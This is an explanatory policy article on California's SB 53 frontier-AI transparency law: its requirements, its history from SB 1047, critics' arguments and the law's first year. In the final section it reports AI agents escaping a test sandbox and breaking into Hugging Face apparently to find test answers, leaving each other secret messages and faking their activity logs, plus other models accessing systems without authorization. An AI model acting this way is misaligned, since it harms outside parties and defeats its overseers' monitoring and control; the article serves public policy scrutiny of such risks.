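# The "toothless transparency" critique of California SB 53

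## What does SB 53 require, and what was left out of it?

Critics of SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI systems, call it "toothless transparency" because it makes companies describe their safety practices without setting any minimum for them. These critics, some of them AI safety advocates, also argue that a company has little reason to change what it does if it writes its own rules and risks a penalty of at most $1 million each time it breaks them.

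Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of "frontier" AI, the largest and most capable models. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, a stricter Wiener bill that Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

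### Who and what the law covers

The law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most of the demanding duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

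Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legal archive AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law does not cover harm of any size from other causes, such as election deepfakes. It also excludes a crash in a company's share price, because lost equity value does not count as property damage.

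### What companies must publish

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. The central ones are which capability thresholds signal a possible catastrophic risk and how the company tests for them, what mitigations it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews those tests and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), its response to critical safety incidents, its internal governance, its use of national, international and industry standards, its rules for updating the framework, and the risks of using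 models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires developers to describe whether and how they manage risks, but it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the September analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A company that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by saying so. Once a company publishes a commitment, though, it must keep it. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in July that companies define their own protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). Companies can also change their protocols. They must review them at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new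 version with a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report is close to a product label. It gives a website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the "system card" that AI companies already tend to publish with a model.

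SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer sends these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The public does not see them.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Companies may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns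 allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Which incidents a company must report

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognizes four kinds:

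1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), that results in death or bodily injury. *Actual injury or death required.*
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. *Actual harm required*, on the natural reading at the scale of the definition, though property damage above $1 billion would do without any injury.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. *Actual injury or death required.*
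4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. *No injury required, but behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.*

If a thief copied the complete weights of a leading model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it to the state unless somebody got hurt. Only the fourth kind of reportable incident, deception by a model, can work as an early warning. The deception must occur outside a test built to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

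The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and give the public a way to report incidents. The codified section, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office will produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year for the Legislature and the governor.

### Whistleblowers

If companies assess themselves, their employees may be the only people who know that a published account is wrong. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee", one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The protection covers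 disclosures to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem, but not disclosures to journalists.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that their disclosure contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

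### Which breaches can lead to a fine

SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can bring a case.

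As enacted, SB 53 sets no higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. The $10 million maximum that some online summaries give for them comes from a July 2025 draft. The law also has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether a company that ignored its framework for a month had committed one violation or many.

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and refrain from misleading statements, but the act sets no fine if they violate any of these duties.

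### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 went through many drafts in 2024, and guides from that spring and summer describe terms that later changed. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) reproduces the version that reached Newsom, enrolled on 3 September 2024.

SB 1047 would have regulated developers' conduct. Under the bill, before training a model that uses more than 10^26 operations and costs over $100 million, a developer must put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut the model down promptly, and adopt a written safety protocol. As under SB 53, the developer writes its own protocol, but the protections in it must be enough, if successfully implemented, to meet a legal duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer cannot release the model if an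 unreasonable risk remains. When judging whether the developer took reasonable care, a court can consider the protocol's quality and compare it with competitors' protocols, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. They would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured.

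Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. These penalties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a developer would not have been fined for a missing document that endangered nobody. The Attorney General could also have sought injunctions and damages, which SB 53's penalty section does not offer.

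Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

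SB 53 does not really answer that objection. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained in September 2025 that small developers can also build risky models. The new bill requires less of large companies, dropping the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown capability and duties to prevent harm. Wiener based it on the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. "Due care" remains only in the preamble, where the Legislature observes that collective safety will partly depend on it.

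### From the July draft to the final text

For a few weeks in 2025, SB 53 was a stronger bill that required yearly third-party audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audits on 16 July, to start in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. The committee's analysis compared self-assessment without independent oversight to letting students grade their own exams. Even these audits were modest, because auditors would not have assessed whether a company's protocol was any good. They would have checked only whether the company had substantially complied with it and whether it was clear enough to judge compliance.

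The July draft would also have required companies to report any theft of model weights and the first time a model reached one of their own danger thresholds. It set fines of up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger, $100,000 for one that was either knowing or dangerous, $1 million for a first violation that was both, and $10 million for each later violation that was both.

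Amendments on 2 and 5 September removed most of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said they were meant to address opponents' concerns, and called the resulting enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. Besides the audits and the top fine, the amendments removed the requirement to publish internal-use assessments and whistleblower protection for contractors, which leaves outside testers uncovered. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation; the Department of Technology now makes recommendations to the Legislature instead. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and added the good-faith exception. The Assembly passed this version 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

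| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None beyond the company's own protocol | None beyond the company's own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Company discloses whether it has one | Not mentioned |
| Third-party audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
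| Theft of weights without injury | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine on developers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10,000 to $1 million; $10 million for repeated knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million per violation |

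A few of the September changes made the bill stricter. The July draft required companies to write, implement and publish their protocols, and the enacted text adds the words "comply with". The maximum fine for an innocent, harmless breach rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and first offenders lost the 30 days they would have had to fix such a breach without paying. In their September letter, the trade groups objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations, which they did not get.

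## Why do critics say the law constrains AI companies so little?

Some critics argue that a company could get all the paperwork SB 53 requires right and be no safer for it, whereas the trade groups worried that the law would punish paperwork errors too harshly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, made a broad version of the critics' argument in a November 2025 brief against using SB 53 as the model for a federal law. The group called SB 53 a good first step for transparency, but objected that it sets no minimum standard, has no system for verifying compliance, and doesn't require a company that discovers a danger to reduce it. The group also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

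### No minimum standard for a framework

Americans for Responsible Innovation slightly overstates its case in saying that a large company could lawfully declare, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A statement that a company has no protocols would probably not meet that definition, and the Attorney General can seek a fine from a company that fails to publish a compliant framework.

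A very thin framework would probably satisfy the law. A company could run one test for each kind of risk, set its danger thresholds far above anything its models can do, and promise to choose mitigations later. No official has the power to reject the framework. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated the law against ten principles of AI governance, gave it nothing better than "partial" on any of them, and described what it requires as "disclosure of intentions". Some of those ratings are irrelevant, such as the one for intellectual property in training data, which SB 53 was never meant to regulate. The low safety rating is based partly on the lack of any ban on deploying a dangerous model, which critics also object to.

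*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve AI companies wrote for themselves and published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The researchers, from SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

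Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strict standard for a young industry. But a company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall can't be blamed on the industry's youth. The scores are limited as evidence about SB 53 because they measure what companies commit to on paper, which may differ from what they do. The study also graded frameworks from before the law took effect, including some from companies the law may not cover.

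The finding most relevant to SB 53 is that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its promise.

Defenders of the law reply that it turns voluntary promises into legal duties. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, SB 53 is the first enforceable regulatory framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. A large developer that ignores its own framework, or lies about following it, now risks a fine. This is a real change, and probably the best answer to the critics. But the risk of a fine also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise promises from the framework, because vague ones are harder to break.

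### Rewriting the framework

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put required safeguards in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The promise, one of the best known in the industry, was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had required stronger safeguards as Anthropic's models became more capable. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, kept the company's existing safeguards but moved some stronger ones, including security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

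Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the most demanding requirements alone. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

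Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, were more forgiving, noting that a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They preferred an open retreat to a promise the company would not keep, but still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

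SB 53 probably never covered the pause commitment, so the February change did not free Anthropic from a legal obligation. To comply with the law, Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In one respect this is worse for the law's defenders, because it suggests that a company can keep its most ambitious promises in a document that the law does not require it to follow. Anthropic could still be liable under the law's ban on false statements if it claimed in its voluntary policy to have a safeguard against catastrophic risk that it lacked.

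If the pause commitment had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have met SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing the new version and a justification, since it published both on the day the new policy took effect. The law does not require anyone to approve a change, and it sets no test for whether a justification is good enough. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a company could drop a safeguard and explain why weeks later. The publication duty applies only to a "material modification", a term the law does not define, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

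Anthropic claimed that SB 53 stops companies' commitments from being "abandoned quietly", which is a modest but real benefit. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. SB 53 now requires companies to explain changes to the documents it covers. If those documents change as often as voluntary ones do, companies will have to publish many explanations. Anthropic lists three further versions of its voluntary policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

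### Who would notice a breach?

Americans for Responsible Innovation says that without audits, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom's working group had urged the state to "trust but verify". After legislators removed the audits, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the enforcement mechanism as more "trust" than "verify".

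The state also has no express right to read what a company redacts. The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to unredacted safety plans. Under SB 53, a court could presumably order a company to hand over the unredacted version, but the state would first need grounds for a lawsuit.

Anyone can see when a company breaches the law by releasing a model without a transparency report. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the company ran the tests described in its framework, so catching this breach depends heavily on who inside the company can safely speak.

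LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* separates reports of lawbreaking from reports of danger. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. Any employee who learns that the company skipped a promised test is therefore protected if they tell the Attorney General. When a company has created a catastrophic risk without breaking any law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report it. LawAI thinks that term could mean a small safety team or a large share of the staff, including everyone who works on information security.

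The statute protects covered employees who make reports before any harm occurs, if they have reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. Some critics have described the protections as narrower than this. In a later article, the San Francisco Public Press listed such early reports as "not protected".

Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Her complaint is fairer when applied to the size of the danger required, since an employee who foresees 49 deaths, and no violation of the law, appears to have no protection under SB 53. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that such conditions will make lawsuits long and expensive. It adds that the act does not specify remedies common in other whistleblower laws, such as back pay.

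SB 53 gives contractors and outside evaluators no whistleblower protection, although AI companies often hire contractors to probe their models for dangerous behavior. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, LawAI notes, though the employee can also sue. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrow coverage. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies, whose trade secrets also deserved protection. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to control where sensitive information goes, but a weaker reason to exclude an outside tester who wants to report confidentially to the Attorney General.

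Hamid Ekbia, who directs a policy institute at Syracuse University, objected that the law relies on individual whistleblowers and "their acts of conscience" instead of holding companies liable. He also thought the law was perhaps the best available in an anti-regulatory climate (Munoz, 2025, *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*).

### Finding a danger and carrying on

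Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to mitigate it, beyond what the company committed to in its own framework. A company that committed to withdrawing a model at a certain level of risk must do so or face a fine, but one that committed only to a review by senior staff just has to carry out the review.

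Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. Williams and Freund point out that such a report could conclude that the risk is unacceptably high and still justify deployment. The public would learn more than most AI companies disclose, but SB 53 would not stop the deployment unless the company's compliance framework ruled it out.

State officials could do little more with the information. LawAI found that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken a law. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to include emergency powers.

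The main reply is that courts can still hold a careless company responsible. Transformer noted while SB 53 was still a bill that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development. A company that had assessed a risk, published a summary and done nothing would also struggle to argue that nobody foresaw the danger. The prospect of being sued may encourage caution, but a suit for damages normally has to wait until someone has been harmed, which is very late for risks on the scale that SB 53 addresses.

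### How much can a $1 million fine deter?

Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours' worth. The companies that SB 53 targets have revenues in the billions, according to the San Francisco Public Press. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, for example, $1 million is 0.01 percent, or about 53 minutes' worth.

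Under California's SB 1047, a company that used $500 million worth of computing power to train a model could have owed up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. But those penalties required harm or an imminent threat, so SB 53 has the higher maximum fine for skipping a test without endangering anyone.

Comparing fines with revenue shows how little a company would feel them, but whether they deter it also depends on what it stands to gain by breaking the rule. A company that cares only about money will break the rule when the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

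Suppose a company can earn an extra $20 million by skipping a month of promised testing and releasing a model early. The table shows its expected fine at a 10 percent and a 60 percent chance of paying the maximum. All figures except the legal maximums are illustrative. The last row assumes that skipping the tests caused harm or an imminent threat.

| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% | Expected fine at 60% |
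|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, counted as one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| SB 53, counted as 30 daily violations | $30 million | $3 million | $18 million |
| SB 1047, first violation, $500 million training run | $50 million | $5 million | $30 million |

The expected fine exceeds the $20 million gain only under SB 1047, and only at the higher chance of payment. At a 10 percent chance, even SB 1047's fine would be too small, so losing the audits may matter as much as losing the larger penalties. If SB 53 treats the whole month as one violation, the company gains more than it pays even if it is certain to be fined.

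A $1 million fine is plenty when compliance is cheap, such as when a required report costs $50,000 to prepare and everyone will notice if it is missing. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on existential risk, criticized other parts of SB 53 but told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message. Without a financial penalty, she said, "there's absolutely no reason to comply." A company may also fear the publicity of a state lawsuit more than the fine itself. SB 53 therefore probably gives companies enough reason to publish their documents, but it is much less likely to make a company delay a valuable product unless the damage to the company's reputation would be severe.

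The table's first two rows differ because SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a framework. Another California AI law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, makes each day of noncompliance a separate violation, at $5,000 a day. A company could argue that the Legislature knew how to write a daily rule and chose not to in SB 53. The state could answer that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. A year-long breach would cost at most $1 million on the company's reading, or up to $365 million if each day counted as a separate violation.

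The San Francisco Public Press arrived at a figure of $20,000 per life by dividing the $1 million maximum fine by 50, its figure for the number of people killed or injured in a mass-casualty event. But SB 53 fines companies for breaking its own rules, such as failing to report an incident or to follow a framework, not for each death. A company that kept to a weak framework and reported the disaster on time could owe nothing under SB 53, however many people had died, while one that had broken several rules could owe several million dollars. Victims and their families could still sue for damages in either case, because SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place.

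## What happened in the law's first year in force?

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over a more serious matter. The two statutes listed on the front of the complaint both predate SB 53. As of early December, there is no public report of a fine under SB 53.

### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

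OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets danger thresholds and the safeguards for each. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said this rating required safeguards against the model misbehaving inside OpenAI, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

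OpenAI answered that its framework had never required these safeguards for such a model. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

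Several outside readers found the wording unambiguous, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI would have a problem even on its own reading, because a company that can't rule out a dangerous capability should assume the model has it. OpenAI had followed that rule for cybersecurity, rating the model High without definite evidence that it met that threshold. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours.

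OpenAI nearly conceded the rest when it wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's activity only after the fact, would not be adequate for the safeguards report at issue. The dispute therefore depends almost entirely on what OpenAI's sentence means.

SB 53 does not say how to settle such a question. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a safety framework the same way, but no court has ruled on this. The law's good-faith exception would only partly help OpenAI, since it covers misleading statements but not failure to follow the framework. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no action over the release. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's account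 of the case, that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

Defenders of the law can fairly say that the allegation was possible only because SB 53 obliged OpenAI to keep a specific promise it had published. But other companies may learn from the case to promise and disclose less, since a vaguer framework and a less candid system card would have given the Midas Project much less basis for its allegation. Mowshowitz observed that the law was punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. He also wrote that he would not delay the release by even a day to avoid a few million dollars in fines.

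Gallagher describes a similar dispute with Google that month. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, Google was probably required to publish a transparency report a week earlier than it did, but outsiders can't confirm which model Deep Think was using.

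### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

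At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm on a scale this one did not reach. Even the loss-of-control category did not apply, because nobody died or was injured.

The remaining category is a model deceiving its own developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary written soon after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide this category into three tests and find room for doubt on each.

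The first is whether the agents used deceptive techniques to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. In July this was unclear, because the agents might have tried every available route to the answers without hiding anything. Stronger evidence of deception came after the hearing, in late August, when the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local reports that they found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking the logs looks very much like deceiving whoever monitors them.

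The second test is the exclusion for evaluations, which covers only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Some press accounts have overstated it, including KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. Their reading is better, because the broader one would let a company avoid reporting almost anything that went wrong during development, as long as it was testing the model at the time.

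The hardest test to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage is strong evidence of a risk of the mass harm that SB 53 addresses. The state could have argued otherwise, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and these agents had done both. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass harm from a single incident. Snow's conclusion was defensible given what the public knew in August, though the question was closer than he made it sound.

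Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company owes the state a report only after establishing that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has materially increased, when the report is supposed to help establish those things. They add that even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a brief summary.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to force companies to report every cyber incident involving an AI company. That answer is sensible for a stolen laptop or an ordinary hack of an AI company's network, but less convincing when the company's own models carry out the attack. SB 53 also failed to cover the incidents that came to light afterwards, including cases where models from Anthropic and Meta accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

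Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, and OpenAI decided what they covered. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

The incident also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had argued then that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that several experts said these models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest risk level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not answer Nolan's questions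 about this. The founder of the Midas Project thought a plain reading supported the experts, but conceded that OpenAI had room to argue otherwise. The threshold refers to software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the agents exploited were severe enough to qualify.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had supported the bill only after Newsom signed it. It now wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and require better cybersecurity throughout development.

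Some observers suspected OpenAI of trying to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of complying could act as a "moat" around established companies (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). OpenAI had made much the same argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that small firms could not absorb compliance costs the way large ones could. Kimura accepted that the new rules might still be necessary.

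The suspicion is weaker if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident deserves more scrutiny. The Next Web describes it as covering conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but apparently would not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own systems and went no further, even though such an incident may be the earliest sign that a company is losing control of its models.

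### The state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

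The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance statute. It does not list SB 53 or the binding agreement that OpenAI made with Attorney General Rob Bonta in 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring. That agreement included safety and security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the state can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

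Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He also alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is very close to what SB 53 forbids. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

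The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. A single defendant would need 400 violations to owe SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, but the total could be far larger if a court treated each misled customer as a separate violation. The court orders probably matter more, since SB 53's penalty section would not let Bonta ask a judge to make OpenAI test its models differently.

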